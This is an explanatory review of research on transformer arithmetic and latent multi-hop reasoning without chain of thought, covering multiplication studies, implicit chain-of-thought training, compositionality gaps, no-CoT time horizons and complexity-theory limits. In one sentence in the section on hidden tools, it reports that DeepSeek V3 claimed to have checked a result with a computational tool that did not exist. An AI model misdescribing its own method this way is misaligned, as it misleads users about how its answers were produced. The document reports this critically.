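The zeros at 15 digits are odd given such a generous tolerance. For one of the study's examples, 492,950,566,229,566 × 177,454,928,531,585, multiplying 493 by 177 and adding 24 zeros gives a result within 0.25% of the answer. A model that scores zero must be failing in some cruder way. It may miscount the digits, making the answer ten times too large or too small, or it may never produce an answer that the scoring software can read.

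The study's other tests raise similar doubts. In one, the models added single-digit products, such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5. All seven models, which ranged from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, scored 100% with 12 products and zero with 30. The researchers call this a "hard architectural constraint" on how many values a transformer can hold at once. But a model that writes out its steps can keep a running total, so it needs to hold only one value. Multiplying two 9-digit numbers by the school method involves 81 such products, and several later models can do it. Since models of such different sizes all failed at the same point, a shared feature of the test is at least as likely a cause as the architecture.

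Another test chained additions, subtractions and multiplications so that each step needed the previous result. Every model scored 100% on two-step chains and zero on 12-step chains. The researchers blame compounding errors and use a 5% error rate per step as an illustration, but that rate would still leave 54% of the 12-step answers correct. Some of the reported percentages, such as 17% and 67%, are also impossible with 50 problems, since each problem is worth two percentage points, so at least some scores must be based on a different number of answers.

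### Do models know the procedure?

Deng takes o1's trouble beyond nine digits as a sign that it has not grasped the method. In the University of Waterloo interview, he says that a student who can multiply 9-digit numbers can easily multiply 10-digit ones. Such a student does know the method, but multiplying two 10-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit products, and the student may still make a mistake or give up. Wrong answers alone don't show whether a model doesn't know the procedure or failed to complete it, so the evidence has to come from its written steps.

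Balter and colleagues compared the probabilities that two Qwen models assigned to a correct intermediate step and a plausible wrong one on 144 problems. When the problem was given as text, both models assigned the correct step a higher probability every time. However, recognising a correct step is easier than producing one, and many of these problems had only two or three digits.

The researchers also trained variants of the two models to imitate particular methods of multiplication, and this made them worse. Among the new errors, they found 20 omitted partial products and no dropped carries. A model omits a partial product when, for example, it calculates 47 × 36 as 47 × 30 without adding 47 × 6. These omissions suggest incomplete execution, but they come from models that the extra training had already disrupted.

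One user asked o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, to multiply two 13-digit numbers. The model explained the algorithm, wrote that carrying it out would take a long time, and gave a wrong answer. When the user told it to follow the algorithm anyway, it got the product right. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that the model knew the method and failed at first because it skipped the steps.

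Some written procedures also require too much work in a single step. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a very small model that got the single-digit products right but failed when its format required it to add as many as nine terms at once. Writing a running total would have divided that sum into manageable parts. On balance, the evidence suggests that reasoning models, at least, fail because their written working is incomplete or badly divided rather than because they don't know the method.

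### Hidden tools and the splitting of numbers

A model that runs code without showing it can multiply numbers of any length, and Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations. The gradual failures of o1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that those models did the arithmetic themselves, since a calculator would not get worse as the numbers grew. The perfect scores of June 2026 don't rule out code execution, although developers who call a model through its programming interface usually have to switch it on. *LLM Mental Math* reports that DeepSeek V3's output described checking the result with a computational tool that did not exist, so a model's description of its own method is not reliable evidence.

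How a tokenizer splits numbers may also cause errors. Llama 3 treats up to three digits as a single token, while Qwen and Gemma models read every digit separately. If a tokenizer splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, the model must work out each digit's place value before it can line up the numbers. Reading digits separately is not enough to ensure accuracy. In Bolton and colleagues' test without written steps, Gemma scored 29%, close to Llama's 25% and far below Qwen3.5-2B's 56%. A model that writes out its steps can first copy the numbers digit by digit, which removes much of the difficulty, though it may lose a digit in copying.

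### What is left of the ceiling

Models have passed the four-digit ceiling of 2023. Models that still write one token after another now solve products that take five times as many single-digit multiplications, so neither the architecture nor token-by-token writing can explain GPT-4's failures at four digits. Dziri and colleagues were right that accuracy falls as the numbers grow, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro starts making more errors at around ten digits, but the fall starts at much larger numbers than their results suggested.

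The tests of 2026 reasoning models stop at about ten digits, so a ceiling at 15 or 20 remains possible. Researchers could test for this by giving a current model random 20-digit numbers to multiply, with code execution off and ample tokens, and requiring it to write out every partial product. Checking each step would show whether the model made occasional slips, skipped part of the work, or stopped following the method.

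## Why does ordinary training fail to teach multiplication in one pass, and what fixes it?

Gradually removing written steps during training, the method that taught GPT-2 Small to multiply 5-digit numbers, also works for 9-digit numbers. With ordinary training, which uses only questions and answers, the same 12-layer network reaches only 29% accuracy even on 4-digit numbers. Here too, "one pass" means that the network writes no intermediate steps, although it uses a separate forward pass for each digit of the answer.

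### What a model must keep track of

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Xiaoyan Bai, Itamar Pres and colleagues set out what each digit of a product depends on. Number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at zero, so that a_0 and b_0 are the units digits. For position k of the product:

s_k = the sum of all products a_i × b_j with i + j = k

ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1)

c_k = the last digit of ĉ_k

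r_k = ĉ_k ÷ 10, rounded down

Here s_k is the sum of the partial products that land in column k, r_k is the carry out of that column, and c_k is the digit of the answer. The running value ĉ_k yields both the digit and the next carry. For 4,728 × 3,965 = 18,746,520, the columns look like this:

| k | Products in the column | s_k | Carry in | Running value ĉ_k | Digit c_k | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
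| 0 | 8×5 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 8×6, 2×5 | 58 | 4 | 62 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 8×9, 2×6, 7×5 | 119 | 6 | 125 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8×3, 2×9, 7×6, 4×5 | 104 | 12 | 116 | 6 | 11 |
| 4 | 2×3, 7×9, 4×6 | 93 | 11 | 104 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 7×3, 4×9 | 57 | 10 | 67 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 4×3 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the thousands digit, k = 3, the four products are 24, 18, 42 and 20, which add up to 104. Adding the carry of 12 from the column on its right gives a running value of 116, so the digit is 6. That carry depends on the six products further right, so the digit depends on ten single-digit products in total. If a model computes the carry as 11 instead of 12, it writes 5 instead of 6.

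The digits the model has already written give it little help. Bai and colleagues had their models write the units digit first, so a model that reaches the thousands digit can see the 0, 2 and 5 before it. Those are only the last digits of the running values. The carries of 4, 6 and 12 are not in the text, so the model has to work them out again or build them from results that its lower layers stored at earlier positions.

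Digits at the two ends are easier because, as with 47 × 83, a few digits of the factors largely settle them.

### Removing the written steps a few at a time

Implicit chain of thought trains a model on written steps so that it can later answer without writing them. An early version appears in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). One network learned to write out the steps, and another learned to imitate the first network's internal states from the question alone. With GPT-2 Small, accuracy was 97% on 4-digit multiplication but only 10% on 5-digit multiplication.

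Deng and colleagues replaced this with a simpler method in 2024. For 12 × 34, they gave the network the digits in reverse order, followed by the partial products 48 and 360 and the answer 408, also reversed:

2 1 × 4 3 = 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4

Once the network could write all of this, they deleted the first token of the working, the 8, and continued training. Then they deleted the 4, then the plus sign, and so on until the answer came straight after the question. For longer numbers they removed eight tokens on each pass through the training data.

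| Digits in each number | Tokens of working, if written | Accuracy after training on answers only | Accuracy after gradual removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 0% | 99% |

The 81 single-digit products in a 9-digit multiplication far outnumber the layers of GPT-2 Small, but the model can compute them in one forward pass because one layer can compute many at the same time. The result therefore shows how much parallel work a forward pass can do, and is weaker evidence about long chains of dependent steps.

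With 11-digit numbers, the method could not train the network to multiply without any written working, although accuracy stayed above 70% while the network still wrote out part of it. Training was also fragile. When Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens at a time from the working for 7-digit numbers, the network failed to learn, and removing tokens from the end instead of the beginning worked much worse. Two 9-digit runs differed only in their random starting point, and one solved the task while the other failed.

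### Inside a model that learned to multiply

Bai and colleagues looked for the smallest case in which gradually removing the intermediate steps works and ordinary training fails. They chose 4-digit numbers and a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer, which select the earlier positions to draw information from. They trained two copies from scratch on the same 80,800 problems. The copy trained with gradual removal reached 100% accuracy, while the copy trained on answers alone stayed under 1%, even after 60 passes through the data. A 12-layer network with eight heads per layer did no better when trained on answers alone.

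The failed model still got about 81% of individual digits right. To see what it was missing, the researchers changed one digit of a question at a time and measured how the model's scores for each answer digit moved. In the successful model, the answer digits responded to the input digits they depend on, but in the failed model, the middle answer digits did not respond to some of those inputs. The researchers also used a simple linear formula to estimate the running value ĉ_k from each model's internal state, and the estimates were much closer for the successful model.

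The successful model divides the work between its two layers. In the first layer, each head at a given position attends to one pair of digits, one from each factor, and stores a blend that identifies the pair and so determines its product. In the second layer, the heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs they need. For 4,728 × 3,965, the pattern that Bai and colleagues found for the hundreds digit places 7 with 5 at the position of the second factor's units digit, and both 2 with 6 and 8 with 9 at the position of that factor's hundreds digit. The pairs that feed the carry, 2 with 5 and 8 with 6, are stored at the position of the first answer digit. Just before the model writes the hundreds digit, the second layer gathers all five pairs.

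Long multiplication computes the carries one after another. This model instead collects the relevant products again for each answer digit, which takes only two levels of attention. Its success is another reason not to assume that a network needs the same depth as long multiplication.

### Why the middle digits stay wrong

During ordinary training, Bai and colleagues' model quickly learned the two rightmost digits (c_0 and c_1) and the leftmost (c_7), and later c_2. It never learned c_3 to c_6. These four digits were by then the only remaining source of error, so the entire training signal came from them, yet the error stopped falling. The researchers concluded that the model was stuck in a local optimum, a state that small adjustments cannot improve even though a much better one exists.

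A likely reason is that computing only some of the contributions to a middle digit barely reduces the error. Suppose a network has found every contribution to the thousands digit of 4,728 × 3,965 except 7 × 6. The total so far, including the carry, is 74, but the thousands digit is the last digit of the complete sum, so it could still be anything from 0 to 9. Training adjusts a network in small steps, each of which must reduce the error a little, and here the error falls only when nearly all the contributions are in place.

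Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found evidence for this in easier arithmetic. Their small transformers, which multiplied numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, also learned the answer from both ends inwards. For sums of four 3-digit numbers, they proved that no single input digit gives any information about the lower digits of the answer unless a carry is also known. The models learned the highest digit first, then the lower ones in descending order. When the researchers stopped training the model on the highest digit, it failed to learn the lower ones too, with error rates near 90%, the rate for random guessing. Learning one digit evidently made it possible to learn the next. They did not run this experiment on products of two 4-digit numbers, so applying the result to Bai and colleagues' stuck model is an extrapolation.

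If the model fails because it lacks intermediate signals, supplying them should help. Bai and colleagues added a second training target. At each answer digit, two heads in the second layer had to predict the running value through a linear readout, and training penalised the squared error. For 4,728 × 3,965, the eight targets would be 40, 62, 125, 116, 104, 67, 18 and 1. With this added target, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy, although it never saw or wrote a chain of thought. Its attention formed a similar pattern of stored and retrieved pairs.

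Both this fix and implicit chain of thought give the network information about intermediate values during training, and both require someone who already knows a suitable procedure.

Training on intermediate results provably helps with the parity problem, in which a network sees a string of bits and must say whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd. Knowing all but one of the secret bits gives no information about the answer. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier proof that gradient-based training on answers alone, with a feasible number of examples and steps, does essentially no better than guessing on large cases. Yet a shallow transformer can represent the solution. With eight secret bits, the first layer combines them into four pairs, the second combines the pairs, and the third computes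 the answer. Huang and colleagues prove that training on all these intermediate results, then blanking them out one level at a time, teaches the network to answer directly. Their proof applies to a simplified transformer whose attention they restricted to match the levels of the calculation, which gave the network part of the solution. The parity results show that ordinary training can fail to find a solution the network can represent, but they don't show that multiplication is hard to learn for the same reason.

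### Does the layout create the problem?

Bai and colleagues describe multiplication as a problem of long-range dependency, because a digit of the answer depends on digits scattered across both factors. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes this, arguing that the distance is an artifact of writing numbers in one line and processing them with a transformer. In schoolbook multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

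Wei's alternative uses binary numbers and a two-dimensional grid. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. In each round, values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where they add up. Every cell in that column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row. When the grid stops changing, the first column holds the answer. A neural network with 321 parameters learned this rule, which it applies to every cell using only the cell's immediate surroundings.

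Wei trained the network on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and it multiplied every tested pair correctly up to 4,096 bits. The largest numbers have about 1,230 decimal digits each, and Wei's figure of 2,467 digits is the length of their product. The tests used only 50 random pairs at each size above 16 bits, but a network that has learned an exact local rule and rounds its output after every step is unlikely to fail on other pairs. The network generalised to much longer inputs than it was trained on, which Dziri and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3 could not do.

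The experiment is weaker evidence about why transformers fail. The starting grid already contains every single-digit product, so the network only has to move and add them. Wei also trained the network to predict the correct next grid from many intermediate grids, which provides the sort of step-by-step information that ordinary training lacks. The network also runs for more rounds as the numbers get longer (4,106 rounds for 4,096 bits), whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Because the experiment changes the layout, the training signal and the amount of serial computation together, it cannot single out the layout as the cause.

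Wei tested five other networks on the same grid, including three transformers, and all of them failed on numbers longer than those in training, so the layout alone was not enough. He reports that all five had predicted single rounds perfectly and failed only when they had to repeat them. That can't be right for one of the five, which processes each cell in isolation and so cannot predict what will move in from neighboring cells. Many of the training grids had already settled, so leaving every cell unchanged would often have been correct, and the reported accuracy may be a poor guide to what these networks had learned.

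Part of the disagreement is over what "long-range" means, and both sides can be right. Bai and colleagues are describing which inputs an answer digit depends on, while Wei doesn't count information that moves one cell at a time as long-range. Changing the last digit of a factor can change every digit of the product. For example, 3,333 × 3 is 9,999, but 3,334 × 3 is 10,002. No layout changes that dependence, but a layout can change how far information must travel in a single step.

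Smaller changes to the way numbers are written also help, without adding intermediate steps. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) describes padding the factors with zeros to equal length and reversing the digits of the product. GPT-2 Small then learned to multiply numbers of up to 15 digits directly, with 84% accuracy on 15-digit numbers, though results were poor when the maximum was 20 digits. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) combines reversed answers with more layers and a larger share of easy examples. According to Wei, this raised accuracy on 5-digit numbers from 0% to 99.9%.

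The simplest change is to put a space between digits, which Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) tested in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*. They trained a six-layer transformer on a million products of 4-digit numbers, with no written steps and no extra target. Three runs with spaces reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy, while the only run without them reached 1%. A transformer predicts each token from the position before it, so without spaces the position that holds one digit must also be used to predict the next. With spaces, the prediction is made from a position that holds no digit. The spaces also give the network extra positions to compute in, and the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

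Satariyan and colleagues then tested whether the network used the carry, which Bai and colleagues' attention patterns could only suggest. They paired problems that nearly always had the same column sum s_3 but had different carries into the thousands column, 10 in the first problem and 5 in the second. They copied the network's internal state after the fifth layer, at the space before the thousands digit, from the second problem into the first. In 84% of cases, the network wrote the digit that fits a carry of 5. The copied state may hold the running value rather than the carry alone, since the two change together in these pairs. Copying worked less well for some other columns because the network first assembled the carry at a neighbouring position.

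### What a network can represent and what training finds

Bai and colleagues' two-layer models are the clearest evidence that, for 4-digit multiplication, the limit on answering at once comes from training. Both models have the same architecture, so the weights that solve the problem were available to both, but gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, found them only with extra guidance. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that for numbers of unlimited length, what a transformer can represent depends on technical assumptions, such as how precisely it stores internal values.

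The claim that ordinary training fails also applies only to particular conditions. Bai and colleagues' model still failed with more layers, but they did not report a run with more data. Deng and colleagues list ten times as many training problems, 808,000, for GPT-2 Small, which reached 29% on 4-digit numbers without written steps. The extra data may be part of the reason, and the model had also already been trained on ordinary text. They cite MathGLM-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on a mixture of shorter and longer problems, which reached 95% on 4-digit numbers and 90% on 5-digit numbers without written steps. Scale and a better choice of examples can evidently achieve some of what the special methods do.

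None of these studies examined the internals of GPT-4 or any later commercial model, so they can't establish why GPT-4 got every 5-digit product wrong when it had to answer immediately. Multiplication is a tiny part of the varied text used to train a general-purpose model, which may fail for different reasons than a small network trained only on multiplication. Satariyan and colleagues cite studies of large pretrained models that found collections of shortcuts, each suited to a certain range of inputs, rather than a procedure for carrying.

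Deng and colleagues found that gradual removal worked less well on the school word problems of GSM8K than on multiplication. After this training, Mistral 7B solved 51% of the problems without written steps, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% with the steps written out. Phi-3 3.8B improved only from 28% to 31%, and reached 74% with written steps. A network can build one plan into its weights and use it for every 9-digit multiplication, but each word problem needs its own plan.

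## How much reasoning fits in a single forward pass?

A question that joins two facts is the simplest test of whether a model can combine steps it has not practised together. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" directly, a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall that he married Yoko Ono, without writing "Lennon" in between. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the linking item, here Lennon, the bridge entity. Models often fail at such questions, even though the reasoning depth is only two.

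### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues gave two-hop questions, many of them about celebrities, to models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The models often answered both underlying questions correctly but got the combined one wrong, a failure the researchers named the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models. They calculated how often a model got the combination wrong when it had got every hop right. A model that knows both facts for 100 questions but answers only 61 of them correctly has a gap of 39%.

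| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. The gap did not shrink between the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

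The limits of a single forward pass can't explain the whole gap, because the two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering and still failed on 31% and 18% of the examples. The prompts may have caused some of these failures. They consisted of ten solved pairs, such as the title *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* followed by 1971, the year its author was born. In the main test, no instruction explained what the number meant, so a model could know both facts and still misunderstand the question.

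### Combining facts or recalling the answer

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate value inside a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 by translating its internal state after each layer into words. When the model gave the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in earlier layers than the Spanish word. But the director's name never appeared when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, so it seems to have gone straight from the film to the year.

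A model can also skip a hop by guessing from words that often occur together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" just because texts about Johansson often mention that country. The researchers checked the 8,693 celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had compiled and found that, for 85% of them, the celebrity and the answer appeared together at least once in a single public collection of training text. Shortcuts make questions easier, so they can't explain the failures that Press and colleagues found, but they may explain some of the successes.

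Yang and colleagues built a test of 7,232 questions that leaves little room for shortcuts. They kept a question only if the name in it and the answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They scored each model only on questions for which it could supply both facts needed, and excluded any it could still answer with the name removed. GPT-4o answered 93% correctly when it wrote out the steps and 7.6% when it didn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the 41 models without written steps, at 8.4%.

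These low scores depend heavily on the mix of questions. Without written steps, GPT-4o answered 84.5% of questions correctly when the bridge entity was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but only 5.7% when it was a year, as in the Johansson example. Years link 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, so they largely determine the overall score. The researchers suspect that models do better with countries because their training text more often presents facts about a country together.

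For OLMo 7B, a small open model, the researchers could search the training data in training order. At some point in training, the model could recall both facts for 110 of the questions. It learned to answer 13 of the combined questions, and for 12 of those it had learned the separate facts first. The name and the answer had not appeared together in the training data for any of those 12. Even a small model can therefore combine facts within a forward pass, though it rarely does.

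The order of the layers may be one obstacle. If a network identifies Lennon only in its 20th layer but stores the fact about his wife in its 10th, the pass has already gone past the layer it needs. Writing "Lennon" solves this, because the next pass starts again from the first layer. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) found that larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second, as one would expect if the bridge entity is often identified too late.

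### Teaching models invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out memorised answers by inventing the facts. In one of their 693 examples, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on the separate facts. For 450 of the examples, the training also included the combined question, answered both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243.

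The models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the city immediately.

To test whether layer order caused the failure, the researchers trained the facts about marriages into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the facts about birthplaces into higher ones. Accuracy stayed at chance. They also point out that about half of the pairs should have been in the right order by luck, so if order were the only problem, the model should have answered those from the start.

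The same model could immediately combine some invented facts if it had seen both in the same training document or if both were in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one it already knew. For instance, the researchers taught it that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts in this experiment and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. The invented people appear in no other text, so these answers can't come from memory or from words that often occur together.

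Balesni and colleagues released their study in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*. In the retitled 2025 revision, they conclude that language models can combine two separately learned facts without writing anything down. They also warn that an artificial experiment can make a model look less capable than it is, just as memorised answers can make it look more capable.

They suspect that the failure with Russ and Hay comes from how fine-tuning stores a fact. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but the second hop needs Hay as the starting point for another lookup. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) supports this explanation. When new facts were stored in the form that the second hop uses, the model combined them more often than it combined facts it already knew. The failure with invented facts therefore came from the training method and is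 not evidence of a forward-pass limit.

Putting the facts in the prompt does not always help. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that each of three other people was born in the same year as someone in the first group. It then asked when one person in the second group was born. No model was reliably right more than a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing among the three years. Llama 3 8B, which is the same size as the largest of these models, answered some of Balesni and colleagues' questions when the facts were in the prompt. Size alone is therefore probably not the obstacle, although the two tests differ in other ways.

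### Longer chains in 2026 models

Newer models also lose accuracy when they have to answer longer questions immediately. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 multiple-choice questions for *Omanic*, each taking four hops (lookups or calculations). One asks which party in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida* was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a committee of 3 from 7 people. The playwright is Bernard Shaw, his country is Ireland, and there are 35 possible committees, so the answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933. The committee calculation doesn't depend on Shaw or Ireland, so the question has four hops but a depth of three.

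| Model | Answering at once | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 45% | 73% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Many of the errors come from missing knowledge. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 the four parts of each question separately, and supplied the correct answers to the earlier parts, it got each of the first three parts right 85% to 87% of the time, but the last only 66% of the time. If errors on the parts were independent, it would get all four right for 42% of the questions.

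Gu and colleagues looked at the questions for which a model got every part right, to separate missing knowledge from failure to combine the parts. On average, models answered about 60% of these questions correctly without written steps and about 82% with them. The 60% probably includes lucky guesses. A model that worked out 47% of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score.

*Omanic* mixes knowledge with reasoning, but *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on three simple kinds of problem that need no outside facts, such as deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros, or whether a path connects two points in a network. With reasoning switched off, accuracy quickly fell to chance. With reasoning on, even at the lowest setting, it was nearly perfect, so the limit lay in the forward pass. However, a forward pass can fail even on a problem that takes little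 depth, such as counting ones, where a solver can count different parts of the string at the same time.

### Measuring reasoning in minutes

Hops are hard to compare across subjects, so researchers have also measured questions by how long people take to answer them. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, extended earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 sets of test questions. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the time people typically need for questions that the model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. To estimate it, the researchers plot the model's success rate against the logarithm of human working time, fit an S-shaped curve, and find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

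GPT-5.5's horizon is about 3 minutes. The researchers also measured difficulty by running OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini eight times on each question and recording the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens.

The time horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues compare this with a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks that models perform with a chain of thought, a figure from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. The two trends separated after GPT-4. They attribute this to written reasoning, which they think produced most of the progress since then. However, the trends come from different kinds of task, so part of the difference may have another cause.

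The 3-minute figure is rough for several reasons. The researchers had human times or ran small trials for some question sets, but relied on estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The trend stayed roughly the same when they used only measured times. Some questions also test recall, and a model may instantly remember something that a person has to work out. But the human times assume a calculator, so hard arithmetic counts as quick work even though the model has to do it unaided. Ward and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound, partly because reasoning models may be unused to answering immediately.

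The horizon also doesn't show how many dependent steps fit into a forward pass, because a network can do in parallel what a person does one step at a time.

### Four-digit products without written steps

The same distinction between work and depth matters in arithmetic. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked 13 recent models to multiply 1,000 random pairs of 4-digit numbers. The prompt included ten solved examples and an instruction to answer immediately. They also tested expressions with five to seven nested operations on numbers between −99 and 99. A shorter example is ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, where "mod" gives the remainder after division.

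| Model | 4-digit multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 51.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 23.2% |

Several of these models get nearly all the 4-digit products right without writing out any steps. GPT-4 got only 4% right in 2023, but it had no solved examples to follow.

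Most of the models in the table did much worse on nested arithmetic than on multiplication. A likely reason is that a network can do much of a multiplication in parallel, but it has to evaluate a nested expression from the inside out. Proofs about fixed-depth networks concern this kind of serial work. The two tasks differ in other ways too. For instance, the remainder of a negative number depends on the convention, so a model could make mistakes that have nothing to do with depth.

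GPT-5.5's scores are the hardest to interpret. The researchers switched off reasoning through a setting and, for most models, started the reply with "Answer:" so the model had to continue with a number. The interfaces for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 don't let users start the reply. If a model wrote out reasoning anyway, the researchers discarded the answer, which can raise the model's score by leaving mainly the easier problems. Outsiders also can't confirm that a company's servers ran no hidden reasoning steps. The rise from GPT-5.2's 33.2% to GPT-5.5's 98.5% may be real progress, but hidden reasoning could produce the same scores.

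Other researchers have run into this problem. Balesni and colleagues left reasoning models out of their comparison of commercial models because it isn't always possible to suppress the chain of thought. *Reasoning about Reasoning* excludes Claude on the grounds that its interface has no option to disable internal reasoning, whereas Baherwani and colleagues tested Claude with reasoning switched off.

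Qwen3.5-397B, a large general-purpose model, provides firmer evidence because anyone can download it. Baherwani and colleagues ran it on their own machines, where they could see everything it wrote, and it solved 90.6% of the 4-digit products without written steps, compared with 99.3% through an outside provider. It scored zero without the ten solved examples, so a low score can reflect the prompt rather than what fits into a forward pass.

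Baherwani and colleagues write that frontier models cannot multiply 5-digit numbers without a chain of thought, but they give no scores for that size. If they are right, GPT-5.5's score would fall steeply from 98.5% at four digits. Balter and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 also drop steeply between four and five digits, and GPT-5.2's 33.2% makes it more plausible that GPT-5.4 wrote little or no working in their test. Even if the limit at five digits is real, it comes from how companies train these models, since the far smaller GPT-2 Small learned to multiply 9-digit numbers directly through implicit chain of thought.

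## What do the mathematical results about transformers rule out?

If some widely believed conjectures hold, a transformer that must answer immediately cannot follow arbitrarily long chains of dependent steps, however it is trained. Writing out intermediate steps removes that limit. Both results are about what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, not whether training will find that setting.

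### TC0, NC1 and P

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the input length, n. Much of it describes computations as circuits, networks of simple operations called gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, much like the depth of a computation graph. In the classes below, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

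- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The circuit may get wider as the input gets longer, but never deeper. Each gate can read any number of values at once and report whether most of them are 1, so one gate can settle a vote among a million people.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve with gates that read at most two values, if the depth may grow with the logarithm of n. Doubling the input then adds only a fixed number of levels.
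- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, and everything in NC1 is also in P. Most complexity theorists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists whether TC0 equals P as an open question.

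### One forward pass stays within TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers in one pass. Their main assumption is logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits in each internal value grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, which is similar to the 16 or 32 bits that real networks use.

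The proof converts each transformer layer into a fixed number of circuit levels. A value with c × log n bits can take only n^c different forms, so a circuit can perform any operation on it with a lookup table, which is large but only three levels deep. Attention also adds up contributions from all n positions, which a TC0 circuit can do in a fixed number of levels. The depth of the whole circuit therefore doesn't change when the input gets longer.

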